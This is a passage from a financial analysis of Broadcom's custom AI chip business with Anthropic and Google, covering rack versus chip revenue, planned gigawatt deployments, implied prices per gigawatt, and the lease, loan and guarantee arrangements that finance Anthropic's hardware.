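The difference matters because Broadcom doesn't manufacture most of a rack. TMTPost's *博通 AVGO*, a July 2026 analysis by the Chinese firm Dolphin Research, compares Broadcom's role in a rack order to a general contractor's. Broadcom provides the chips and the overall design, and other companies make the cables, power supplies, cooling and cabinets and assemble the rack. Broadcom records the price of the whole rack as revenue. If it supplies only the chips, the customer or the owner of the hardware buys the other parts elsewhere, and Broadcom's revenue falls even though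 the customer gets the same number of TPUs.

TMTPost estimates that TPUs make up only about 25% of a rack's value. That figure is based partly on the market's guesses about how much revenue Broadcom would lose, so it doesn't confirm them. It also leaves out the networking chips that Broadcom can still sell for the same racks. The article mixes up the two new TPUs, assigning the v8i to MediaTek and the v8t to Broadcom, so it should be read with some care.

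It suggests two reasons for the change. Complete racks were convenient while Anthropic's orders were small, but became poor value as the orders grew. Anthropic also wanted more control over its supply chain and less dependence on Google and Broadcom. Both reasons are plausible. A company that plans to fill several gigawatts of data-center capacity has good reason to avoid a contractor's markup on cables and cabinets, and it can bargain with the manufacturers directly.

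Broadcom has continued to list racks among its products since June, and Tan mentioned them again in September. Anthropic's lease also sets prices per pod, which makes sense only for working machines.

Most of this is consistent because what Broadcom makes differs from what Anthropic leases. TPUs have to be installed in racks before anyone can use them, and Broadcom can promise Anthropic complete machines under a lease while other manufacturers supply everything but the chips. On the same June call, Tan said that Broadcom was "providing the compute capacity to Anthropic". The April filing also mentions components for "Google's next-generation AI racks", but Broadcom sells those parts for racks that belong to Google.

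Tan's September remark is harder to reconcile with "no rack". He may have meant another customer, or racks left over from the 2025 orders. Broadcom was still delivering against those orders in 2026, and if it has converted them from racks to chips, the original values of $10 billion and $11 billion are no longer a guide to what it will bill.

The change makes Anthropic's expected first place more meaningful. With both Anthropic and Google buying chips, a difference in Broadcom's revenue from them would mostly reflect how many chips each company buys and at what price.

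### The revenue behind the orders

Anthropic placed its first Broadcom order long before it had the sales to support it, counting on future growth. The order was worth $10 billion, more than seven times Anthropic's revenue of $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

When Anthropic announced the multi-gigawatt agreement in April 2026, it put its run-rate revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace of sales) at more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled from 500 to 1,000 in less than two months.

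Quarterly revenue is a more reliable measure because it counts sales that have already happened. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from Rijo's report on the November prospectus. The first-quarter figure is Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.29 billion minus its second-quarter revenue.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | not listed |
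| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | not listed |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +144% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | +47% |

Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was more than 12 times its level a year earlier. Growth has slowed in both percentage and dollar terms, with Anthropic adding $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the spring and $5.4 billion in the summer. Revenue still grew 47% in the summer quarter, and it would more than quadruple in a year if that rate continued.

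Anthropic also ran short of computing capacity. It spent $5.0 billion, almost 30% of its revenue, on short-term compute in the third quarter, and told investors that this cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. Ordering capacity years ahead is risky for Anthropic if its growth stalls, but ordering too little has already left it buying more expensive short-term compute.

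## From gigawatts to dollars

By Tan's figures, Anthropic will account for about half of the custom-chip capacity Broadcom supplies in 2027, well ahead of Google. The dollar amount is harder to work out because Tan's revenue outlook implies one price per gigawatt, and later on the same call he gave another about twice as high. At the higher price, the deployments he had listed for Anthropic and OpenAI alone would bring in more revenue than Broadcom's outlook for fiscal 2027.

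### Planned deployments

The figures below show the capacity added each year. They come from the September call, with some details from the June call, transcribed in AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*.

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| OpenAI | first shipments | 1.3 GW | over 5 GW |
| Meta | first shipments | part of 3 GW | rest of the 3 GW |
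| Google | no gigawatts given | tens of billions of dollars | tens of billions of dollars |
| Two unnamed customers | first shipments | $6 billion ordered by June, some for late 2026 | not given |
| All six, as added up by Stacy Rasgon | not given | about 10 GW | about 20 GW |

Meta's 3 gigawatts are hard to divide between years. Tan said in June that deliveries of the first gigawatt would begin in the second half of 2027. Perhaps half a gigawatt will ship before Broadcom's fiscal year ends that October.

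### How much is left for Google

Tan gave gigawatt figures for three of the four big customers, but not for Google. Subtracting the other customers' figures from the totals in the last row gives an estimate of Google's share.

In September Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, asked Tan to confirm the totals of 10 gigawatts in 2027 and 20 in 2028. Rasgon said Anthropic and OpenAI made up about 6 gigawatts of the first total and about 15 of the second. Tan agreed that one could add up the gigawatts this way. He then described the 30 gigawatts as what all six customers together would want over the two years if their data centres were ready in time.

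For 2027, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts and OpenAI's 1.3 leave 3.7 for the other four customers. Google would trail Anthropic even if it took all 3.7. If Meta takes 0.5 and the two unnamed customers together take about 0.7, Google gets 2.5, half as much as Anthropic.

These figures for Google are inferences, and they may partly reflect Rasgon's own guess, since he must have included an estimate of Google's capacity that Tan hadn't supplied. But Tan himself gave the 2027 total in June, when he said "We are planning to ship 10 gigawatts". The total would have to be at least 11.3 gigawatts for Google to match Anthropic, and about 12.5 if Meta and the other two also get their chips, so rounding seems unlikely to explain the gap.

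For 2028, the same subtraction leaves about 5 gigawatts for Google, Meta and the two others. If Meta takes 2.5 of those, Google gets no more than 2.5, which would mean no growth from 2027. Tan said he expected Google to grow, so the 20-gigawatt total is probably a little low or Meta will take less that year. Either way, Google would still be far below the 10 gigawatts planned for Anthropic.

### Two prices for a gigawatt

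Rasgon also divided Broadcom's revenue outlook by the gigawatts. The calculation gives the same answer for fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028:

$115 billion ÷ 10 GW = $230 billion ÷ 20 GW = $11.5 billion per gigawatt

Rasgon told Tan that his figure was $11–12 billion, compared with about $40 billion suggested by a competitor, and asked whether that was the right level. Tan didn't correct him. Instead, Tan took the comparison as support for his own claim about the low cost of XPUs, telling Rasgon "you made my point exactly".

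Near the end of the call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with later generations of chips. This time Tan said that Broadcom was seeing $20–30 billion per gigawatt and expected it to stay there. He called this Broadcom's "content", meaning the value of its own products in a customer's gigawatt. He gave the range twice in Statementdog's transcript, so it's unlikely to be a slip of the tongue.

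The two answers can't both describe the same 10 gigawatts. The table shows how much capacity the outlook would cover at different prices. The $15 billion row uses the low end of an older range, $15–20 billion, which an analyst attributed to Tan in June.

| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Capacity covered by $115 billion | Revenue from Anthropic's 5 GW | Revenue from all 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
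| $11.5 billion | 10 GW | $57.5 billion | $115 billion |
| $15 billion | 7.7 GW | $75 billion | $150 billion |
| $20 billion | 5.8 GW | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| $30 billion | 3.8 GW | $150 billion | $300 billion |

Broadcom's fiscal 2027 outlook covers about 4 to 6 gigawatts at $20–30 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic and OpenAI alone plan to deploy 6.3 gigawatts, and Broadcom also expects to sell Google tens of billions of dollars of TPUs. At $30 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts alone would cost more than Broadcom expects to take in from all its AI customers.

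The higher range also fits badly with Tan's claim about GPUs. If the competitor's figure is about $40 billion, half of it is $20 billion, so nearly all of Tan's range is above half. (The transcript prints the 40 in brackets, which may mean that the transcriber wasn't sure of it.)

On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen pointed out that 10 gigawatts at $15–20 billion each came to much more than the roughly $100 billion Broadcom was then forecasting. Tan answered that revenue per gigawatt would rise with each generation of chips, which would widen the gap. Earlier on the call, he had told another analyst that revenue per gigawatt was relatively stable.

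### Can the figures be reconciled?

Part of the gap could come from a mismatch between calendar and fiscal years. If Tan's gigawatts were for calendar 2027 and his revenue for fiscal 2027, the revenue would cover a period that starts and ends two months earlier. If shipments doubled smoothly every year and reached 10 gigawatts in the calendar year, the fiscal year would contain about 8.9. That would raise the implied price per gigawatt only from $11.5 billion to about $13 billion. Tan probably meant fiscal years for both, in which case no adjustment is needed.

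Customers could also receive their chips later than planned. Tan agreed in June that Broadcom would ship more of the 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2027 than in the first, so a short delay could push a good deal of revenue into fiscal 2028. But for the price to reach $20 billion per gigawatt, more than 4 of the 10 gigawatts would have to ship after fiscal 2027. They would add to the next year's shipments, and the revenue outlook for that year is just as low relative to planned shipments. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the $345 billion for both years covers about 17 of the planned 30 gigawatts, so the other 13 would have to ship after October 2028.

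The delay between shipping a chip and switching it on has the opposite effect. If customers take six months to install chips and the business doubles every year, Broadcom would ship about 14 gigawatts in a year when customers installed 10, because many of the chips would be for the following year's larger deployments. If Tan's 10 gigawatts are installations, Broadcom would be earning closer to $8 billion per gigawatt than $11.5 billion.

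Deliberate caution explains some of the gap. Tan said that Broadcom "can ship significantly more" than the outlook implies but worried about whether customers could deploy the chips on time. CRN reports that the forecast seemed conservative to some analysts on the call. Tan also told Rasgon that Broadcom judged that "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts would go into production over the two years. That would be an odd description of 17 gigawatts. If he meant 25, the price is about $14 billion per gigawatt.

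The gap would remain even if Broadcom had left a fifth of the 2027 plan out of its outlook out of caution and the two-month calendar difference also applied. The outlook would then cover about 7.1 gigawatts at $16 billion per gigawatt, which is within the older range of $15–20 billion but well below the new one.

The $115 billion also includes networking, some of which Broadcom sells to companies that don't use its XPUs. Tan said in June that these sales were substantial. They aren't tied to the 10 gigawatts, so excluding them lowers the price per gigawatt. At their recent share of AI revenue, XPUs alone would bring in about $84 billion, or $8.4 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of XPUs and the networking Broadcom sells with them should therefore bring in between $8.4 billion and $11.5 billion.

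The difference between racks and chips looks like a more promising explanation. Anthropic's 2025 orders were for complete racks and came to $21 billion for roughly a gigawatt, at the low end of Tan's range. If Broadcom now sells only chips, as Tan said in June, it earns much less revenue per gigawatt. Going from $21 billion to $11.5 billion would be a drop of about 45%. TMTPost's rough estimate that TPUs make up 25% of a rack's value would imply an even bigger drop, to about $5 billion plus revenue from any networking chips Broadcom still sold.

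The $35 billion of financing for the first gigawatt also supports the lower estimate. Broadcom could receive $20–30 billion of that only if it supplied most of the equipment, whereas $11.5 billion, a third of the total, is about what one would expect for processors and networking chips.

XPUs brought in about $41 billion in fiscal 2026 if they made up about 70% of Broadcom's $58 billion of AI revenue. If Broadcom had recorded the full $21 billion from Anthropic that year, Anthropic would have accounted for more than half of XPU revenue and already been the largest customer. But Tan said it would become the largest in 2027. Broadcom may have recorded some of the $21 billion in another year, or converted some of the racks to cheaper orders for chips. Or Tan may rank customers by capacity, and Google may have taken more than a gigawatt in 2026.

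The racks explanation still has a problem, because Tan said Broadcom's content would stay at $20–30 billion, and future sales are supposed to be mostly chips. Perhaps he meant complete systems that Broadcom arranges for customers even when other companies make most of the parts. Whatever he meant, $8–12 billion is the better figure for estimating what each customer will spend in fiscal 2027, since it's the only one that fits both his revenue outlook and his deployment plans.

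### When Anthropic comes first

The price per gigawatt matters less for the ranking than for Broadcom's revenue. Suppose a gigawatt costs $20 billion and Broadcom can supply only 5.8 of the planned 10. If it cuts every customer's delivery by the same proportion, Anthropic gets 2.9 gigawatts and pays $57.5 billion, the same as it would pay for 5 gigawatts at $11.5 billion each, and it still has half of the total. The ranking changes only if Anthropic bears more of the shortfall than Google or pays less than Google for the same capacity.

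The next table estimates fiscal 2027 spending on XPUs alone, because Tan was ranking XPU customers. It assumes that every customer pays $8.4 billion per gigawatt and that OpenAI takes 1.3 gigawatts. In every row except the second, it also assumes that Meta takes 0.5 gigawatts and the two unnamed customers take 0.7.

| Assumption | Anthropic | Google | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers receive what they planned | 5 GW, $42 billion | 2.5 GW, $21 billion | Anthropic |
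| Google also takes everything set aside for Meta and the two others | 5 GW, $42 billion | 3.7 GW, $31 billion | Anthropic |
| A third of Anthropic's chips ship after October 2027 | 3.3 GW, $28 billion | 2.5 GW, $21 billion | Anthropic |
| Google buys 1.5 of Anthropic's 5 GW and rents them to it | 3.5 GW, $29 billion | 4 GW, $34 billion | Google |

In the first row, Anthropic would still finish ahead of Google if delays cut its planned 5 gigawatts by nearly half, provided nobody else took the chips it didn't use.

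But another customer might well take the chips that Anthropic isn't ready for. Anthropic and Google both buy the v8i, and Google says it is short of supply. If Broadcom could send those chips to Google, every gigawatt moved would reduce Anthropic's total and increase Google's by the same amount. Moving 1.25 gigawatts, a quarter of Anthropic's plan, would produce a tie. In the third row, Google would overtake Anthropic, with about 4.2 gigawatts to Anthropic's 3.3. Broadcom's contracts may not allow this, and Google would need somewhere to put the chips.

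Late shipments are also more likely to reduce Broadcom's fiscal 2027 revenue from Anthropic than from Google. Broadcom was already shipping the v8i to Google in 2026, so Google can receive the chip throughout fiscal 2027. Anthropic expects to deploy its 5 gigawatts of v8i during 2027, and a delay of a few months could push much of that past the end of the fiscal year in October.

The last row covers the less likely case in which Anthropic rents from Google Cloud the 1.5 gigawatts that Tan added after April. Google would then narrowly stay in first place. Even if Anthropic gets all 5 gigawatts through Broadcom, Google still has to buy chips for the cloud capacity it rents to Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's demand for TPUs will appear in Broadcom's sales to Google.

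The two companies could also pay different prices. Google would have to pay twice as much per gigawatt as Anthropic to spend the same total in the first row, or about 35% more in the second. That seems unlikely for similar chips, especially as Google is a long-standing customer buying its own design. Any complete racks that Anthropic still receives would increase its spending and widen its lead.

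### How analysts' estimates compare

The bank Macquarie sees a "$40 billion Anthropic opportunity" for Broadcom, according to the headline of Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks*, published a week after the September call. If that is 2027 revenue, it works out to $8 billion per gigawatt for Anthropic's 5 gigawatts, close to the $42 billion in the first row. If it covers several years, Macquarie expects far less from Anthropic than Tan's plans imply.

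AlgeriaTech's *The Filing That Rewrote AI’s Supply Chain* cites an HSBC estimate that Google's TPUs account for $22.1 billion, or about 78%, of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. That implies a total of $28.3 billion. Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2025, including networking, was only about $20 billion, so HSBC was probably forecasting fiscal 2026, before Broadcom's sales exceeded expectations.

HSBC also estimates that TPUs make up only 58% of the custom chips Broadcom ships. By its figures, each TPU brings in about 2.6 times as much revenue as the average chip from Broadcom's other custom-chip programmes. Google and Anthropic both buy TPUs, so this gap matters little to which of them ranks first. It would matter if Google were competing with Meta, which uses its own chip.

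If Google's purchases in fiscal 2026 were anywhere near $22 billion, the $21 billion in the first row would mean no growth in 2027. That would be surprising for a customer that is short of supply, so the real figure is probably higher. If XPU revenue is $84 billion and purchases by OpenAI, Meta and the two others are unchanged, Google and Anthropic would tie at about $31.5 billion each. Google's spending would have to grow about 43% from HSBC's $22 billion, which would not be unusual when Broadcom expects to double its AI sales. But for Google to reach $31.5 billion within Broadcom's outlook, Anthropic would have to receive only 3.75 of its 5 gigawatts. If Broadcom finds enough extra supply to beat the outlook, Google can grow that much and still come second.

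## Who pays: leases, loans and Broadcom's guarantees

Anthropic can't pay up front for gigawatts of hardware, so outside lenders are buying most of it and Anthropic will repay them through rent. Lenders arranged $98 billion for this in two 2026 deals. Broadcom promised to cover up to about $72 billion of their losses if Anthropic stops paying, and it has separately agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion.

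### How the money moves

In both deals, investors lend money to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. The SPV uses Anthropic's rent to repay the investors with interest.

The SPV pays Broadcom when it buys the chips, so Broadcom doesn't have to wait years for Anthropic to pay. Anthropic gets the computers long before it has earned enough to buy them. Thuener, Broadcom's finance chief, said on the September call that the company was helping the leading AI labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and the large investments they must make first, SiliconANGLE reports.

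The arrangement gives lenders some protection because the SPV owns the racks. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its other creditors would have little claim to the racks. But the SPV depends on rent from its one tenant, Anthropic, a five-year-old company that made an operating loss in its latest quarter. Broadcom's guarantee gives the lenders a much stronger company to fall back on.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

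Broadcom calls the guarantee a backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the racks. If it took over the lease, Broadcom would pay the rent itself and presumably charge another company to use the racks. Selling the racks would raise money at once, but possibly much less than Anthropic still owed.

Under the October deal, Broadcom has to make up the difference if the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount, according to *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* (董, 2026), a Chinese digest of Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reports. For example, if Anthropic stops paying when it still owes $40 billion, the guaranteed amount is 72.5% of that, or $29 billion. If the racks then sell for $12 billion, Broadcom pays the other $17 billion. It pays nothing if they sell for $29 billion or more, and the full $29 billion if they are worthless.

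Broadcom told the US securities regulator on 27 October that it could owe at most about $43 billion once the hardware is in place, according to the summary in Equibles' *AVGO · Broadcom Inc* (2026). If that is 72.5% of the lease amount, the lease amount is about $59 billion. This is slightly less than the $63 billion, before interest, that the SPV is raising, so the lease amount in the formula is probably closer to the cost of the equipment than to the total rent Anthropic will pay.

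Broadcom's risk falls as Anthropic pays down what it owes. The table assumes that the racks cost $60 billion and that Anthropic owes the full amount at the start and pays it down evenly over five years.

| Years into the lease | Anthropic still owes | Most that Broadcom could pay | Resale value at which Broadcom pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 billion | $43.5 billion | 72.5% of the original price |
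| 1 | $48 billion | $34.8 billion | 58% |
| 2 | $36 billion | $26.1 billion | 43.5% |
| 3 | $24 billion | $17.4 billion | 29% |
| 4 | $12 billion | $8.7 billion | 14.5% |

Most of the danger is in the first two years, when used racks have to hold much of their value, which could be difficult. Google says the v8i does up to 80% more inference per dollar than Ironwood, which it announced a year earlier. If the next generation brought a similar gain, a buyer comparing only performance and price would pay at most about 56% of the original price for year-old racks, just under the 58% in the table. During a shortage, buyers who couldn't get new chips might pay more.

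Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI turned out much weaker than expected, and other labs would then have less use for its machines. TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's GPUs, because most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips. Broadcom would do much better if Anthropic defaulted because it had lost its customers to a rival, since the rival would need more computers to serve them.

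### June: $35 billion for the first gigawatt

On 9 June Broadcom (2026) announced the AI XPV platform, a framework for a series of financing deals, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as its first investors. The companies designed it to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of Broadcom's custom chips and networking equipment through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Apollo led the first deal, which raised $35 billion. It pays for just over a gigawatt of hardware for Anthropic at sites based on Fluidstack's infrastructure, with deployment starting in mid-2026. The amount and timing fit the gigawatt of Ironwood chips that Anthropic ordered in 2025.

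Broadcom's announcement didn't mention a guarantee, but the company disclosed in a filing that its backstop could reach $29 billion, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report published by KSL. That maximum would cover 83% of the money raised. The leases run for five years.

Broadcom could therefore lose more on this gigawatt than it receives for it. Anthropic's two Ironwood orders came to $21 billion, or less if Broadcom has converted some of the racks to chips. The SPV also has to pay for other companies' equipment, and Broadcom appears to be guaranteeing part of that too. A loss of $29 billion is unlikely, because it would require a very early default and nearly worthless racks.

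### The $42 billion in convertible notes

Broadcom agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Broadcom would lend the money by buying convertible notes, which are debt that can be converted into Anthropic shares. The loan could cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion TPU lease.

Anthropic doesn't have the $42 billion yet, and it doesn't expect to sell any of the notes before its stock-market listing (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Broadcom can also name a financing partner, so another investor might provide some or all of the money and take on the risk.

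The notes carry 9% interest, according to Rijo's report on the contracts. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and paid the interest in cash, it would owe about $3.8 billion a year, or 5% to 6% of its revenue at the summer's pace. If the notes turned into shares, Anthropic would not have to repay the loan, but its existing shareholders would own less of the company. Reuters reported that the listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. At that value, $42 billion of shares would be 2.1% of the company, or 4.2% at half that value.

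Anthropic gave Broadcom some security in April 2026 by putting cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances, according to KSL's report on the prospectus. Anthropic also warned that some defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately while also limiting its use of the $42 billion loan to pay them.

### October: $63 billion from the banks and Blackstone

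By August, Broadcom was seeking a much larger deal. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company wanted more than $60 billion to pay for chips for Anthropic and others, and was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone. When Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced the financing on 26 October, Apollo was not among the lead investors, and the money was for Anthropic's hardware alone. The announcement didn't mention the AI XPV platform.

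The $63 billion will go to a new special-purpose vehicle, which will buy Broadcom's custom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027.

The SPV is borrowing the money as first-lien and second-lien debt. A lien is a lender's legal claim on property if the borrower doesn't repay. If the racks have to be sold, the proceeds go first to the first-lien lenders. Whatever is left goes to the second-lien lenders, who usually charge more interest because they're more likely to lose money.

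| | First lien | Second lien |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, according to Reuters' sources | about $43.5 billion | about $19.5 billion (the remainder) |
| Amount, according to the Wall Street Journal | about $42 billion | about $18 billion |
| Who is providing or arranging it | Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley | Blackstone, for about $9 billion |
| Broadcom's guarantee | yes, for the full amount | none |

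The Wall Street Journal's amounts, which 董 quotes, add up to only $60 billion. Reuters' figure for the first lien fits the 72.5% formula better, since 72.5% of $60 billion is exactly $43.5 billion. The banks and Broadcom probably chose the percentage to make the guarantee match the first-lien debt. The other $3 billion may cover fees, interest or reserves.

In the earlier example, Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding on the lease, down a third from $60 billion. If both debts had also shrunk by a third from Reuters' figures, the first-lien lenders would be owed about $29 billion and the second-lien lenders about $13 billion. Together that is slightly more than $40 billion because the SPV is borrowing $63 billion, rather than $60 billion. The $12 billion from selling the racks and Broadcom's $17 billion would repay the first-lien lenders in full. The second-lien lenders would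 get nothing unless the racks sold for more than $29 billion.

First-lien lenders are therefore relying mostly on Broadcom, and second-lien lenders on Anthropic and the value of its racks. The companies describe Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the second lien, which suggests other investors had not yet committed to the rest.

Broadcom's maximum guarantee grew from $29 billion in June to about $43 billion in October, but fell from 83% to 68% of the money raised. Investors without a guarantee took on a larger share of the risk in October.

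### Do the loan and the October deal cover the same hardware?

The $42 billion in notes and the roughly $42 billion of first-lien debt are separate debts. The SPV owes the first-lien debt, which it uses to buy hardware. Anthropic would have to repay the notes and could spend the proceeds on leasing hardware.

The SPV in the October deal is probably buying some of the TPUs covered by the $125.2 billion lease. The investors said their deal was part of the computing agreement Broadcom had announced earlier, with deliveries starting in 2027. This matches the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing, and the lease appears to cover the same capacity.

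But it isn't buying all of it. The roughly $59 billion in lease amounts behind Broadcom's guarantee is just under half of $125.2 billion. Anthropic could use the notes to pay rent on the SPV's racks, or to lease the hardware that the October deal doesn't cover. The companies haven't said how much will go to each, so adding $42 billion to $63 billion would probably overstate how much hardware they have paid for.

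The choice also affects how much Broadcom could lose. If it lends Anthropic a dollar and Anthropic uses it to pay down the lease on the SPV's racks, the most that Broadcom could owe on its guarantee falls by 72.5 cents, so its total exposure rises by only 27.5 cents. If Anthropic spends the dollar on other hardware, Broadcom's exposure rises by the full dollar.

### How much of 2027 has financing

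Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts in 2027. At June's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, the October deal pays for 1.8 gigawatts, and the remaining 3.2 would cost another $112 billion.

The $63 billion probably pays for something much closer to 1.8 gigawatts than 5.5. The summary of Broadcom's October filing refers to complete AI racks, and the deal's lease amounts come to less than half of Anthropic's commitment for what appears to be 3.5 gigawatts. The higher figure is possible because the announcement mentions only Broadcom's chips and networking equipment. Broadcom's revenue outlook implies that those cost about $11.5 billion per gigawatt, so $63 billion would pay for 5.5 gigawatts, more than Anthropic's whole plan for the year.

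If so, Broadcom needs more financing for its forecast to come true. Google will buy roughly 2.5 gigawatts in 2027 if Broadcom's customers take what they have planned, so Anthropic would remain in second place with 1.8. The notes could close the gap. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and could spend it on hardware at $35 billion per gigawatt, it would get another 1.2 gigawatts, for a total of 3. It could also spend money from its listing, or Broadcom could arrange another SPV. Deliveries start in 2027, so the companies still have some time, but Broadcom's fiscal year ends in October.

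### Is Broadcom paying for its own sales?

Critics call arrangements like these circular financing. A supplier lends to a customer, or guarantees its debts, and the customer uses the money to buy the supplier's products. The supplier's sales then depend on its own willingness to take risks as well as the customer's demand. If the customer fails, the supplier can lose future sales and money on equipment it has already sold.

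Anthropic's case has most of these features. It plans to pay Broadcom and its partners $125.2 billion under the five-year lease, and Broadcom has promised to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. Google, which designs the chips, has promised Anthropic another $20 billion, according to 董. Some of the money Anthropic spends on TPUs could therefore come from the companies that profit from them.

Nvidia has done the same thing on a larger scale. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using "a massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom had to follow. The Information, a technology news site, called Broadcom's guarantee in the June deal a risky move to boost demand for its chips, and a bigger gamble than Nvidia's because Broadcom has less money.

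The two guarantees could add up to $72 billion. Broadcom had $19.6 billion in cash and $64.9 billion in debt on 3 May 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Equibles puts its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, at $13.7 billion for the quarter that ended in August. At that pace, Broadcom would take about 16 months to generate $72 billion. It could probably survive paying the full amount, but it would have little left in the meantime for dividends, share buybacks or repaying its own debt.

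Further guarantees would be more worrying. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom did two in less than five months, and its plans require many more. One bank estimates the total financing at $370 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of that as it has so far, about 73%, its guarantees would reach $270 billion. Even $370 billion may be too low for the AI XPV platform's full 20 gigawatts, which would cost $700 billion at June's price.

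These guarantees would not all be at their maximum at once, because Anthropic would be paying down earlier leases as Broadcom signed new ones. But nearly all of them would depend on the same two labs. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co, an investment bank, called this "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could also limit how much Anthropic can get.

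Anthropic could normally respond to a price rise by delaying a payment, threatening to leave or borrowing elsewhere to buy other chips. All of these are harder when its supplier is also its lender and guarantor. Broadcom also has a conflict of interest, because it sells the same TPUs to Google and custom chips to OpenAI. If it ran short of supplies, it might favour Anthropic to avoid having to pay out on its guarantees, or favour a safer customer to avoid giving more guarantees.

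### Broadcom's defence

Tan said in September that investing in Broadcom's customers "makes economic sense". After the October deal, he said it showed that investors were willing to pay for the growth in AI computing. That is partly true. Banks and investment firms examined Anthropic's business before committing tens of billions of dollars, and Blackstone agreed to put about $9 billion into debt that Broadcom doesn't guarantee. Blackstone stands to lose much of that money if Anthropic fails, so its decision is evidence that an outside investor thinks Anthropic can pay.

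The banks' decision is much weaker evidence. Broadcom guarantees all of the first-lien debt, so a bank that trusted Broadcom could take part despite serious doubts about Anthropic. Broadcom's guarantees cover at most about $72 billion of the $98 billion that the two deals are meant to raise.

Broadcom's case also assumes that an AI lab can bring in about $30 billion of revenue a year from each gigawatt. If Anthropic's five-year lease covers 3.5 gigawatts, it costs roughly $7 billion a year per gigawatt, less than a quarter of that revenue. The rest would leave plenty of room for buildings, electricity and staff, even though Anthropic uses part of its computing capacity to train new models, which earn nothing until they are finished.

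The difficult part is finding customers for all the new capacity. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. Another 5 gigawatts, each earning $30 billion a year, would add $150 billion and more than triple that. This is conceivable, since Anthropic's revenue grew even faster over the past year, but growth slowed in the latest quarter. The $30 billion is also an average, and the next gigawatt may earn less. Anthropic is short of capacity now, but if it had more computers than its customers needed, each gigawatt would bring in less.

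Anthropic's stock-market listing could also reduce the risk to Broadcom. Anthropic would raise cash from new investors and could more easily raise more later by selling further shares to the public. Lenders could then accept a smaller guarantee from Broadcom or none at all, which is a good reason to think of the guarantees as temporary. But Anthropic will need to finance many gigawatts within about a year of listing, and it hasn't yet shown that it can borrow on this scale without Broadcom's help.

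Broadcom thinks it probably won't have to pay on the October guarantee, according to 董. That's plausible while Anthropic is growing and computing capacity is scarce. But the guarantee will be largest when all the hardware is in place and Anthropic has paid little of the lease, probably in late 2027 or early 2028, so today's conditions are only a partial guide to the risk.

### How the banks nearly withdrew

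The October deal almost collapsed, according to 董's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account. Some of the banks considered pulling out in the weeks before the announcement because interest rates had risen, AI looked riskier, and they thought the terms no longer paid enough. Tan negotiated with bank executives over the final weekend. He agreed to a higher interest rate and stronger protection against losses, and the banks stayed.

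Investors had already bought a lot of AI debt. Companies had raised more than $455 billion for AI worldwide since the start of the year, according to Bloomberg, and many banks were still trying to sell earlier loans. Some sold them at a discount to free up money for new loans. Morgan Stanley struggled to find buyers for a bond issue of only about $300 million for a data centre in Kansas City, even after roughly doubling the yield.

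The Wall Street Journal reported that Apollo hadn't finished selling some of the debt from the June deal to other investors. Apollo said it had sold all of it.

The banks want to sell around $21 billion of the first-lien loan as bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027, once Broadcom has started delivering chips. The bonds would run for about five years and repay principal gradually. Broadcom's guarantee should help the banks sell them to insurers, pension funds and other investors who buy only high-quality debt. But the banks have promised to cap the interest rate the SPV will pay. If investors demand a higher rate at the time of the sale, the banks will have to offer the bonds at a discount or keep the debt.

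### Falling AI shares and the next deal

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, but the effect of that fall on the October terms is hard to separate from the effects of higher interest rates and the surplus of debt. Doubts about whether AI spending would be profitable contributed to both the fall in shares and lenders' tougher demands. Equibles' figures imply that Broadcom's shares were at about $329 in mid-October, almost a third below their high for the past year. Investors had therefore already become more cautious about Broadcom, the loan's guarantor, when the banks were negotiating.

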